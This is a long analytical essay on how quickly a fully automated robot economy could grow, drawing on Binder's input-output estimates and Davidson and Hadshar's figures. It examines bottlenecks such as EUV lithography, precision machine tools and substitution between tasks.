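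Binder took his recipes from the American tables for 2017. He used 398 of the 402 industries, the ones for which the tables include both the industry and its product. He used other government data for how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has and how fast they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and buildings and other structures lose 2 to 4 percent.

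The fastest-growing mix, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, consists mainly of construction, machinery and metals.

| Industry | Share of American output now | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals, such as steel | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
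| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Machinery's share rises sixteenfold, while construction's rises only fourfold because it is already a large industry. This economy resembles the one Feldman described, although he did not count buildings and machines separately. The shares use today's prices, which would change a great deal if the economy moved towards this mix.

### What it costs to replace workers

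In Binder's estimate, robots and data centres take up less than 2 percent of output because he expects them to be cheap relative to the people they replace. He assumes a humanoid robot's body costs $30,000 to mass-produce. A robot working around the clock does the work of about four people. If that work is worth $30 an hour, it covers the cost of the body in six weeks.

The computing is harder to price. Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing would match a human brain, but the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. At Carlsmith's central figure, one server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling.

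Under these assumptions, replacing a factory worker takes about $11,000 of capital, while employing one costs $70,000 a year. Including the cost of robots and computing therefore lowers the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56 at current levels of plant use. If both cost ten times as much, the rate would be 0.33.

### From free labour to costlier mining and delays

The growth rate depends heavily on how many hours a week the machines run. Binder uses four levels of machine use, based mostly on a Census Bureau survey of American factories. "Full production" removes idle time from existing shifts. "Emergency" use means running around the clock, as in wartime, but with realistic stops for maintenance. The highest level has no stops. Binder revised the costs of robots and computing in May 2026, which lowered his results moderately. The table gives the revised yearly rates, and each row keeps the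 assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Current use | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to build and install | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
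| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. If it reinvested everything, it would double in 9 to 14 months.

The last column is an extreme case. American construction equipment works about 40 hours a week, and it would have to work more than four times as long, including at night and in bad weather. The emergency column is more plausible, but it relies on managers' estimates of what their plants could produce. Binder also assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be about 0.025 lower in the emergency column and 0.09 lower in the last column.

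The third row doubles the capital that mines and oil wells need, to allow for poorer deposits. Binder says this also covers a switch from fossil fuels to renewable power, but his own model of the switch gives a much larger effect. The rate at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.45 if solar panels and batteries supply all the energy, and to 0.50 if nuclear plants do. These rates use projected costs for 2030 and do not yet include construction delays. An industry without fossil fuels would grow more slowly than the table suggests, and Binder's later article puts its doubling time closer to two years than one.

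### How construction delays slow growth

Delays matter more in a fast-growing industry. A factory that takes an extra year to build sets back an economy growing by 3 percent a year only slightly. In an economy that doubles every year, the same materials could have produced twice as much capital by the time the factory opens.

A simple model has one kind of capital that never wears out. Each unit makes a new units of capital a year, and each new unit takes T years to start work. The capital that starts work today therefore comes from the industry as it was T years ago, when it was smaller. The growth rate must satisfy:

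g = a × e^(−gT)

If a is 0.8, the industry grows at 0.8 a year without a delay, at 0.59 with a half-year delay and at 0.49 with a one-year delay. Doubling a to 1.6 would double the growth rate without a delay, but would raise it only from 0.49 to 0.75 with a one-year delay. More productive machines increase growth less when most of the time is spent waiting for new factories.

In Binder's full model, the delay is the average time that materials wait before they are useful, which is about half the construction time. In a factory that takes a year to build, the first steel beam waits twelve months and the last machine waits almost no time. The table's delays are one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which implies that a typical building takes about a year. Current practice is close to that, since most factories take one to two years and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in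 168 days. If the average wait for buildings were two years, the rate at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, before any allowance for costlier mining.

### How much would people consume?

For the last row of the table, Binder uses a standard economic formula for how fast an economy should grow if people value consumption both now and later:

growth rate = (g − ρ) ÷ η

Here ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. If ρ is small, people save about 1 ÷ η of what the economy could reinvest. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, so the formula gives savings of between about half and nearly all of that amount.

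Weitzman used the same kind of reasoning for Feldman's planners, but neither formula predicts what firms and governments will do. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high, because a country that reinvested half its output would soon fall behind one that reinvested everything. He estimates a doubling time of 20 months if half of output is reinvested. Growth would be slower if owners spent output on luxuries such as yachts, and faster during an arms race.

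### Do other countries' tables give the same answer?

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD members, using tables with 45 industries each. He excluded Ireland, where foreign companies book profits that Irish factories did not earn, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data looked wrong. Rates for the other 16 countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with Japan at 0.50 and an average of 0.54. The American rate is also 0.54 in these tables but 0.61 in more detailed ones, so Binder thinks more detail would raise the other countries' rates too.

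This makes it unlikely that the result depends on some peculiarity of the American economy. It does not test the method, though, since an error in how Binder measures capital would affect every country. All 18 countries are also fairly rich and use similar machinery. Binder could not find reliable data for China, the world's largest manufacturer, but he expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

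### Changing the production methods

American factories use methods that make sense when workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap. But in an automated industry, robots would do the work for about 8 percent of today's wages, and capital would be extremely valuable. In the third part of his series, Binder estimates how much faster the industry could grow by using existing methods that suit these conditions.

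He is most confident about removing inputs that only people need. Mining companies rent offices, run payrolls and buy lunches, and the 2017 tables count all of this as part of the cost of ore. The basic growth rate is 0.68 with more detailed construction delays, which he shortened by assuming that robot crews work around the clock and lose no time to permits. Removing offices, drivers' cabs and similar costs raises it to 0.88.

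Shorter-lived buildings could also shorten the doubling time. Suppose a factory building costs $100 million and lasts 30 years, while a flimsier one costs $70 million and lasts 10. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the durable building costs about $8 million a year in interest and wear, and the flimsy one $10.5 million. But if capital could otherwise grow by 70 percent a year, the durable building costs $73 million a year and the flimsy one $56 million. Binder also discusses the case for cheap, disposable infrastructure in Forethought's podcast episode *How fast is post AGI growth*.

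His other two changes are to run every plant more like the best ones and to use more robot labour in place of specialised equipment. With all four changes, the rate reaches about 1.3 to 1.4.

American industrial history supports the idea that capital could be more productive. The American economy's von Neumann growth rate, calculated as if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades firms replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed per ton of steel. If cheap robots can do the workers' jobs, an old steelworks design with many workers and little machinery may be better for growth than a modern one.

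Binder therefore used a computer to choose among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 goods comparable across at least some of those years. Using only the goods he could compare most reliably, and leaving out what people need, he gets 1.12. Using all 97 goods, along with the better-run plants and shorter-lived capital, he gets between 1.69 and 1.84.

His overall estimate is a rate between 1 and 2, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The top of that range is much less secure than the bottom. The limits on how cheaply firms could build each kind of equipment are guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and aren't based on measurements. The 1947 methods were also used to make 1947 products, and a dollar of machinery from that year may not do the same job as a dollar of modern machinery, even after adjusting for inflation. It seems reasonable to expect some gain from changing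 methods, but not to count on a doubling time of four months.

### Getting there from today's economy

An economy cannot grow at its von Neumann rate until it has the right mix of industries. At first it is short of capacity in the industries that make capital goods, because machinery has to rise from 1 percent of output to 17 percent.

A simplified version of the transition treats the automated industry as separate from the rest of the economy. Outsiders invest a fixed sum F in it every year, and it reinvests all its own output. After t years its capital is:

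K = (F ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The United States spends about 13 percent of GDP on physical capital. Binder calculates that if all of this went to the automated industry, total American output would double in about five years. With only 0.1 percent of GDP, it would take about twelve. Investing 130 times less adds only about seven years because the industry can make up the difference in about seven doublings, each taking roughly a year. The size of the initial investment therefore matters much less than the growth rate.

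However, this version assumes that investors can turn money straight into the right machines. Binder's fuller model follows 71 industries and limits each one to its installed capacity. An imaginary planner decides where new capital goes, while people keep consuming as much of everything as they do now. Existing trade continues, but American factories have to produce any additional output.

Even if the planner wants more shoes or electricity, the best plan over a long enough period is to move to the fastest-growing mix first and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey can save time by detouring to the motorway. The best policy Weitzman found for Feldman's model had a similar pattern.

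In the model, machinery and metals double within months because they start so small that the rest of the economy can easily supply what they need. Energy takes longest. Every industry uses it, so it is already a large part of the economy, and power stations need about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as his best single measure of the economy's size. The table gives doubling times in years at emergency use.

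| Share of output invested | No construction delay | Average delay of half a year | Average delay of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible. The second doubling is faster because the economy has many more machine builders by then. It takes another 2.3 years if half of output is invested and the delay is half a year. By about year 4, the economy has more than 20 million robots, up from almost none at the start, although this figure leaves out construction delays.

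### How this compares with Feldman's trade-off

Holding consumption at today's level is like setting λk to 1 in Feldman's model, where investment then grows at its maximum rate from the first year. Binder's economy cannot reach its maximum rate so quickly because it has many kinds of capital, and the planner has to enlarge the machine industries before they can equip everything else. Lowe found the same problem when he separated machine tools from tractors.

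Investing more than about 70 percent of output does not speed up the transition, because the capital freed by cutting consumption further, such as restaurant kitchens and hair salons, can't be used to make machines. Binder also let the planner dismantle existing buildings and equipment and reuse the parts. This saved a few months at most, because people still needed most of the capital and much of the rest was housing.

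Heavier investment leads to higher consumption much sooner than it did for Feldman's planners. In the worked example, this took 13 years. In Binder's model, capital reproduces itself several times as fast, so investing 60 to 80 percent of output gives higher consumption than lower investment rates within a few years. Living standards also do not have to fall at the start, because people give up only the additional consumption that the new machines could have provided.

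The robots reduce the conflict between wages and investment that troubled Dobb, but do not remove it. Someone must still feed the people who no longer earn wages. Binder's planner keeps producing food for them, but the model does not cover who would pay for it.

The model may be too optimistic about the first few years, because it assumes that capable AI, working robots and willing investors are available from the start. Firms would first have to build robot factories and learn how to run them. But businesses would probably have started expanding machinery and chip production before AI could do every job, which would shorten the transition.

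### Two rougher estimates

In a 2025 Forethought note on automated industry, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar figure with much simpler arithmetic. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

Davidson and Hadshar first compare American manufacturers' output with their physical capital. In 2022 manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Their page prints billions, but these totals are in trillions.) If manufacturers spent all that value on duplicating their capital, they could pay for a second set in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of labour, and that good AI management could cut the time by a factor of two to four. They estimate a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

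The factories would take two years to pay for a second set, but that is not their doubling time. If each new factory immediately helped build more, the capital would grow at a rate of 0.48 a year and double in 1.4 years. Wear of 10 percent a year would lengthen the doubling time to 1.8 years. A bigger problem is that the $5.4 trillion, unlike Binder's tables, leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that supply the factories and would have to grow with them.

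Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate, which they trust less than the first, starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as an average worker, would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But a growing robot industry would have to build new factories instead of renting existing ones, and hurried construction is expensive. For these reasons, they raise the doubling time to between one and two years, then reduce it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

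A robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast an industry can double. In Binder's figures, a robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the industry takes about a year to double because most of its capital is buildings, machinery and power stations.

Binder's agreement with the note is not independent confirmation, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's project, with suggesting the comparison of output and capital. Davidson and Hadshar are also less definite about the real world than their two estimates suggest. Their appendix concludes that robots would initially take on the order of a few years to double, not months or decades. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong, while the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

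Before robots take over the work, AI will make human workers more productive by giving them constant advice, according to the note. The note suggests a one-time gain of about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. This is probably too high for an industry that is short of machines. Better management can reduce waste and speed up repairs, but extra workers cannot make a lathe cut ten times as fast.

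Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn from experience. In the economy as a whole, they report, costs halve after about three doublings of production. If the doubling time for robots started at one year and followed this pattern, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. The industry would then double infinitely many times within six years, so the pattern must break down at some point. They suggest days or weeks as a limit on the doubling time, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But these animals do not have to smelt steel or build power stations, so they are at best weak evidence about how fast factories could copy themselves.

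### What could make these estimates too fast

Binder's capital figures may make growth look easier than it is, because they value equipment at its current worth instead of its cost when new. Suppose a factory has 100 machines that each cost $1 million new and last 20 years. If their ages are evenly spread and they lose value steadily, they are worth $50 million in total. They make $30 million of new machines a year, and $5 million of that replaces worn-out ones. Growth appears to be 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5 a year. But a second factory with the same output needs 100 new machines, which cost $100 million. Even though none of those would wear out for 20 years, the industry could grow at only about 0.3 a year. How much this affects Binder's result depends on how well real machines keep working as they lose value.

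His recipes also describe established factories with experienced suppliers, but in an industry that doubled every year, half the factories would always be in their first year of operation. The machinery plant at Ranchi ran at a fifth of its capacity seven years after it opened, and even AI managers would have had to wait for castings there.

The estimate also assumes full automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before the industry needed more workers, because people could move over from the other 19 tasks. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. He expects AI to be able to do the remaining tasks by then, which is plausible but adds another forecast to the estimate.

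Jones and Tonetti's growth accounting suggests a different reason for caution about what automation alone can do. They find that automation has helped US growth mainly by replacing people, who improve slowly at a task, with machines, which have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster. Binder holds technology fixed, so all the growth in his analysis comes from making more machines. Such growth is possible in principle, but past growth from automation is not good evidence for it.

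Raw materials might not keep up either. Davidson and Hadshar guess that they will, because substitutes and better mining have overcome past shortages. One reader of Forethought's note replied that for most of history people lived at the limit of what their land could support. Both are right about the periods they describe, but industry did not double every year in either period.

Vasco Grilo, who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on a forum, thinks the analysis shows that such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because input–output tables cannot show when AI will be able to run a steelworks or whether governments will let it build thousands of them.

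They also cannot show that the loop is closed. Binder leaves trade out of the calculation, which amounts to setting the outside share in the previous section's formula to zero. When an American machine builder buys a Japanese controller, the table records only that it bought electronics. The calculation then treats the controller as if an American factory had made it with the average methods of American electronics firms, even if none of those firms can make one.

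Binder has separate recipes for 398 industries, but his figures for how much capital they need cover only about 70 broader groups. He therefore assigns a chip factory the same capital requirement per dollar of output as other electronics makers. If chips or precision bearings need much more capital than the average for their group, the automated industry would grow more slowly than he calculates. If it could not make them at all, its growth would depend on how many it could buy.

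## Which inputs would be hardest to make inside the loop?

Advanced chips and very precise machine tools would probably be the hardest inputs for a self-copying industry to make. They account for little of the industry's capital, but only a few firms in the world can make the equipment needed to produce them. Energy appears hardest in input–output tables because the tables measure how much capital each industry needs, not how hard its work is to learn.

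### How payback time limits growth

In the fourth part of his series, Binder derives a separate growth limit for each industry. An industry's payback time is how long it must run to make the amount of its own product needed, directly or indirectly, to duplicate its capital. A closed economy that needs the industry cannot grow faster than 1 divided by that payback time.

In the two-industry example from the previous section, steelworks that make $1 of steel a year need $2 of machines. Building those machines, and replacing what wears out along the way, takes $1.25 of steel. The payback time for steel is therefore 1.25 years, and the economy cannot grow faster than 0.8 a year. It grows at half that rate because new machine builders need steel too.

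The table gives Binder's figures for an economy in which robots do all the work around the clock.

| Industry | Payback time with today's energy | Growth limit (per year) | Payback time if solar panels supply all energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 9.0 | 4 days |
| Electricity | 30 days | 12.3 | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19.1 | 19 days |
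| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20.1 | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 35.8 | 10 days |

Most of these limits are far above the growth rate of the whole economy, which is only 1.15 a year with today's energy. The exception is solar electricity, whose payback time limits growth to 0.64 a year. The whole economy grows at 0.48 a year when it runs on solar.

Computing has the shortest payback time because expanding data centres uses up little computing. The chips, steel and buildings that data centres need count towards other industries' payback times, so this result doesn't mean that a chip industry could copy itself in ten days.

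Delays tighten the limit. If P is the payback time and T is the average delay before new capital starts work, both in years, the limit g satisfies:

g × P × e^(gT) = 1

This is the earlier formula for construction delays, with 1 ÷ P in place of a. For machine tools, the limit falls from 12.6 a year without a delay to about 1.2 with a two-year delay and 0.6 with a five-year one. An industry with a payback time of 29 days can therefore double every year only if the average delay is under about four years.

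### Could energy reproduce itself in weeks?

Today's solar panels take about a year to produce the energy that went into making them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. As with factory buildings, durability is worth less when growth is fast, so Binder designed a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. The film contains two light-absorbing layers, each half a micrometre thick.

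With batteries and 1,000 km of power lines included, this system would generate the energy needed to build it in about 10 days. Binder adds the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in building and supplying them, and finds that the system could double in 16 days. If the factories were as capital-intensive as today's, doubling would take about a month, not counting delays. These figures are limits on energy production alone, and other industries might be slower.

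The design depends on technology that nobody has used at this scale. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. The solar panels contain caesium, and enough panels to supply 100 terawatts, between five and six times the world's present energy use, would need about 310,000 tonnes of it. Known reserves are at most 190,000 tonnes, though Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible.

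Even this stripped-down system needs silicon switches to convert the panels' current to a higher voltage. A plant that makes the switches has to run for 151 days before the energy that has passed through it equals the energy used to build it, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell. Binder concludes that energy and bulk materials are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from physics alone.

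### The dispute over chips

One reader replied to the first part of Binder's series that advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck. Doubling it every year with current technology could be difficult because chip-making is very complex and has long lead times, and the reader was not sure that more spending could make up for this. The reader added that the limit might appear only after several doublings, and that growth might still be fast overall.

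Binder answered that chips are a small share of the necessary capital, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that an industry can make up for long lead times by making more. Suppose the economy grows at 0.7 a year and a chip-making machine takes two years longer to build than other equipment. Manufacturers must then start about four machines for every one they finish. If chips and chip-making machines are 2 percent of all capital, this raises the total capital needed by about 6 percent and lowers the growth rate to roughly 0.66.

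The tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* support this for equipment in general. When new buildings wait half a year on average, the growth rate is 0.68 if equipment starts work at once and 0.58 if all of it waits half a year too.

The answer is convincing for an industry that is growing steadily and whose makers know what they will need. It is less convincing at the start, when the makers have room to build one machine and suddenly need to start four. A speaker in a Hoover Institution talk draws a similar distinction. If chips suddenly become unavailable, everything that uses them suffers, however little they cost. Over a longer period, firms can shift resources, and the loss depends more on what the input costs than on the value of the products that need it.

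Binder also said he was describing steady growth, not the transition from today's economy. He accepted that his model might miss a chip bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry, and said he would look into it.

### What a broad category can hide

The American tables list semiconductor machinery as its own industry. American firms mostly make the machines that add, etch and inspect layers on a chip, and none makes a complete machine for printing the finest patterns. The calculation therefore treats these printing machines, like the Japanese controller in the previous section, as if American firms could make them.

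Binder's use of an average capital figure for electronics could also greatly understate the capital needed. Suppose advanced chips make up 5 percent of an electronics industry's output and need $5 of capital per dollar of yearly output, while the other 95 percent needs 50 cents. The average is about 73 cents. If advanced chips make up 20 percent of the electronics a self-copying industry needs, the average rises to $1.40, and a calculation based on the old average understates the capital by almost half.

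More detailed data would list, for each kind of machine, the number of makers, yearly output, building time and special parts. Economists could then see which machines have only one maker, and the fastest that maker has ever expanded. Much of this data is already public for extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. For the finest patterns they need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and cannot pass through air or glass. A laser produces this light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second inside a vacuum, and curved mirrors direct the light onto the silicon.

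Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). ASML depends on a few specialists. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors, the German firm Trumpf makes the laser, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in California. Zeiss says that if one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, the tallest bump would be about 0.1 mm high.

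According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. That is a rate of 68 a year. In February, TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026) gave a figure of roughly 50 a year, and the difference probably reflects rising output.

A Samsung engineer who develops AI for a chip factory writes in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that customers wait 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation at the customer's factory.

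ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). At that pace, capacity would double in about 2.6 years, much more slowly than Binder's automated industry would. ASML expects even this to fall short of demand, and some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030.

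These plans fall short of the fastest possible expansion because a company that builds too many factories loses money when orders fall. ASML is looking for ways to add more capacity in 2028. It also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more silicon, so chip output can grow faster than the number of machines.

Chips already limit how fast firms can expand AI. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, C. C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, repeats a customer's view that TSMC's silicon, not electricity, is the bottleneck. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, predicts that EUV machines will become the tightest limit between 2028 and 2030.

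According to the same notes, supplying a gigawatt of AI chips takes about 3.5 EUV machines. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots by year 4, doing the work of about 80 million people. By a rough estimate, with one 12-kilowatt server for every 130 people's worth of work, the robots would need 7.4 gigawatts of chips. Supplying those chips would take about 26 EUV machines, which is five months of ASML's production.

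But this calculation uses Carlsmith's central estimate of how much computing matches a human brain. If the true figure were 100 times higher, which is within his range, the robots would need about 2,600 EUV machines. The forecast in the notes is that only about 700 will exist by 2030. So whether EUV machines would hold back a robot industry in its first few years depends mostly on how much computing each robot needs. The calculation also leaves out the AI systems that would do design and office work.

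Many of a robot's other chips, such as those that control its motors, can be made without EUV light. One of Binder's readers suggested that firms could expand production of these simpler chips fairly easily, even if EUV machines remained scarce.

### China's attempt to build its own EUV machine

Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, so China's attempt to make one is the closest existing test of how quickly a country can replace this input. China can still buy ASML's older machines, and it accounted for 23 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used these older machines to make chips by a 7-nanometre process, printing the finest layers in several steps. Nikkei's *The great nanometer chip race* reports that SMIC has been trying to go beyond 7 nanometres with Huawei's help.

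Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Precise optics were among the hardest parts to reproduce.

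ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with EUV light didn't go on sale until 2019. If the Chinese team succeeds by 2030, it will have gone from prototype to working chips in about five years instead of eighteen. The team had some large advantages, since it knew the method worked, could hire people who had worked on it, and could take apart used equipment. Making a few chips would also be much easier than building dozens of reliable machines a year.

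### Precision machine tools

Many firms make machine tools, but far fewer make the most precise ones. The leading producers include Mazak, Okuma and Makino in Japan, the German-Japanese group DMG Mori, and several smaller German and Swiss specialists.

The accuracy of these machines depends largely on a few parts. Bearings keep the spindle from wobbling, ball screws and guide rails move the tool in a straight line, encoders measure its position, and the controller corrects its path. Heat also affects accuracy. A steel screw one metre long grows by about 12 micrometres when it warms by 1°C, so a machine that must cut to within 2 micrometres has to hold the screw's temperature to about a sixth of a degree or measure the change and correct for it.

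Many machine tool makers buy these parts from specialists, as South Korean and Taiwanese firms did. Fanuc and the German firm Siemens supply many of the controllers, and Germany's Heidenhain and Britain's Renishaw are leading makers of encoders. The factories that make some of these parts need very precise machine tools themselves.

China makes and buys more machine tools than any other country, but it has struggled to replace the best imported ones. Chinese officials call machine tools "industrial mother machines". In 2009 the government began a national programme to develop advanced computer-controlled models. A technology roadmap published in 2015 set targets for Chinese firms to supply more than 70 percent of the home market for high-end machines by 2020 and more than 80 percent by 2025. A widely quoted industry estimate put their share at only about 6 percent in 2018. That figure is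 rough because "high-end" has no fixed definition, but the share was clearly far below the 2020 target.

The policy continues in the Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan, which call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in several technologies, including chips and industrial mother machines.

Trade totals make China look more self-sufficient in machine tools than it is. In 2023 it imported roughly $6 billion of metalworking machine tools and exported somewhat more. But many of the exports were cheaper, simpler machines, while factories that make aircraft parts or precision moulds still bought imported machines.

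### What could AI shorten?

The Chinese programmes suggest that human engineers need at least a decade, and sometimes much longer, to replace the most difficult machines without the original makers' help. An automated industry might get that help by paying ASML for its designs and having Zeiss train its machines, just as India's steelworks came with foreign engineers. But even ASML, which already has the designs and the suppliers, would take more than two years to double its capacity under its current plans.

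AI could help people design machines, find the causes of faults and train technicians faster. The Samsung engineer expects all three to speed up with an AI that can do all office work on a computer at ten times human speed. Physical trials would still be needed, because a chip goes through thousands of steps and a change in one can cause defects hundreds of steps later. One batch can take months to pass through the factory, and makers of the most advanced chips have historically needed one to two years of trials to get enough working chips from each batch.

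If engineers need six rounds of trials, each with three months of production and one month of analysis, the work takes two years. If AI cuts each analysis to a day, it still takes about a year and a half. Engineers could shorten it further by testing many changes in the same round, and faster analysis might help most there. Better simulation could remove some rounds, but the engineer doubts that it could replace them all.

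He estimates that AI would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14 percent a year to between 17 and 18 percent over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. He calls this a guess. The estimate is probably too low for a longer period, because the physical delays he lists total less than the time construction now takes. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, for example, but a factory takes two to four years to build. Robots could also help the firms that build factories and EUV machines more than the chip factories themselves, which already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair.

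The engineer says he would change his mind if AI helped ASML raise its output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's planned increases would bring it to about 110, not counting any capacity it adds in 2028.

### Weak links and where the freed resources go

How much AI could help depends on whether more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that it can do so only to a limited extent. Their model combines the output Yᵢ of many tasks as follows:

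Y = Z × (∫ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Z is general productivity and αᵢ is the importance of task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

Suppose there are only two equally important tasks, designing machines and testing them, and σ is 0.5. The formula becomes Y = 2 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If AI makes design 100 times as productive while testing stays the same, output rises by about 98%, and even an infinite amount of design would only double it.

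Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data since 1950 and simulate what continued automation would do. Growth speeds up over the next 75 years and reaches at least 5 percent a year, but the change is slow. Output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher by 2060. Two versions of the simulation follow very similar paths for those 75 years. In one, machines eventually take over every task and growth becomes explosive. In the other, people keep a few tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them.

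The numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call the paper very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated at different dates. Their forecast is also based on past experience and describes gradual automation, while Binder asks what would happen after full automation.

A common reply to the weak-links argument is that resources freed from one task can move to the task limiting output. For example, people and machines no longer needed for design can do testing instead. Suppose that in the two-task example each task starts with half the resources, and they can move freely. Putting about nine tenths of them into testing maximizes output, raising it 3.3-fold instead of twofold. But even with unlimited design productivity, output could only quadruple.

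Jones and Tonetti's results already allow for this, because firms in their model can move workers and capital freely between tasks. The reply would be a stronger criticism of a model in which workers and capital could not move. In real factories they move slowly. A chip designer, for example, cannot polish an EUV mirror the next day.

Moving resources helps an industry more if it can copy its machines and those machines can do the scarce task. If robots could polish mirrors, even at a hundredth of the usual efficiency, the extra capital required would slow growth, as it did for the industry that made its own outside goods, but there would be no fixed ceiling. More robots would not help if only a few hundred people at Zeiss could do the work and they were already fully occupied.

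*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* points out that chipmakers have used better hardware to make better hardware for decades, and that their industry has outgrown the world economy without growing explosively. That gives some reason for caution. People designed and ran the factories throughout, so this history is not evidence of what would happen if machines did both, but better chips alone did not remove the other limits on making more chips.
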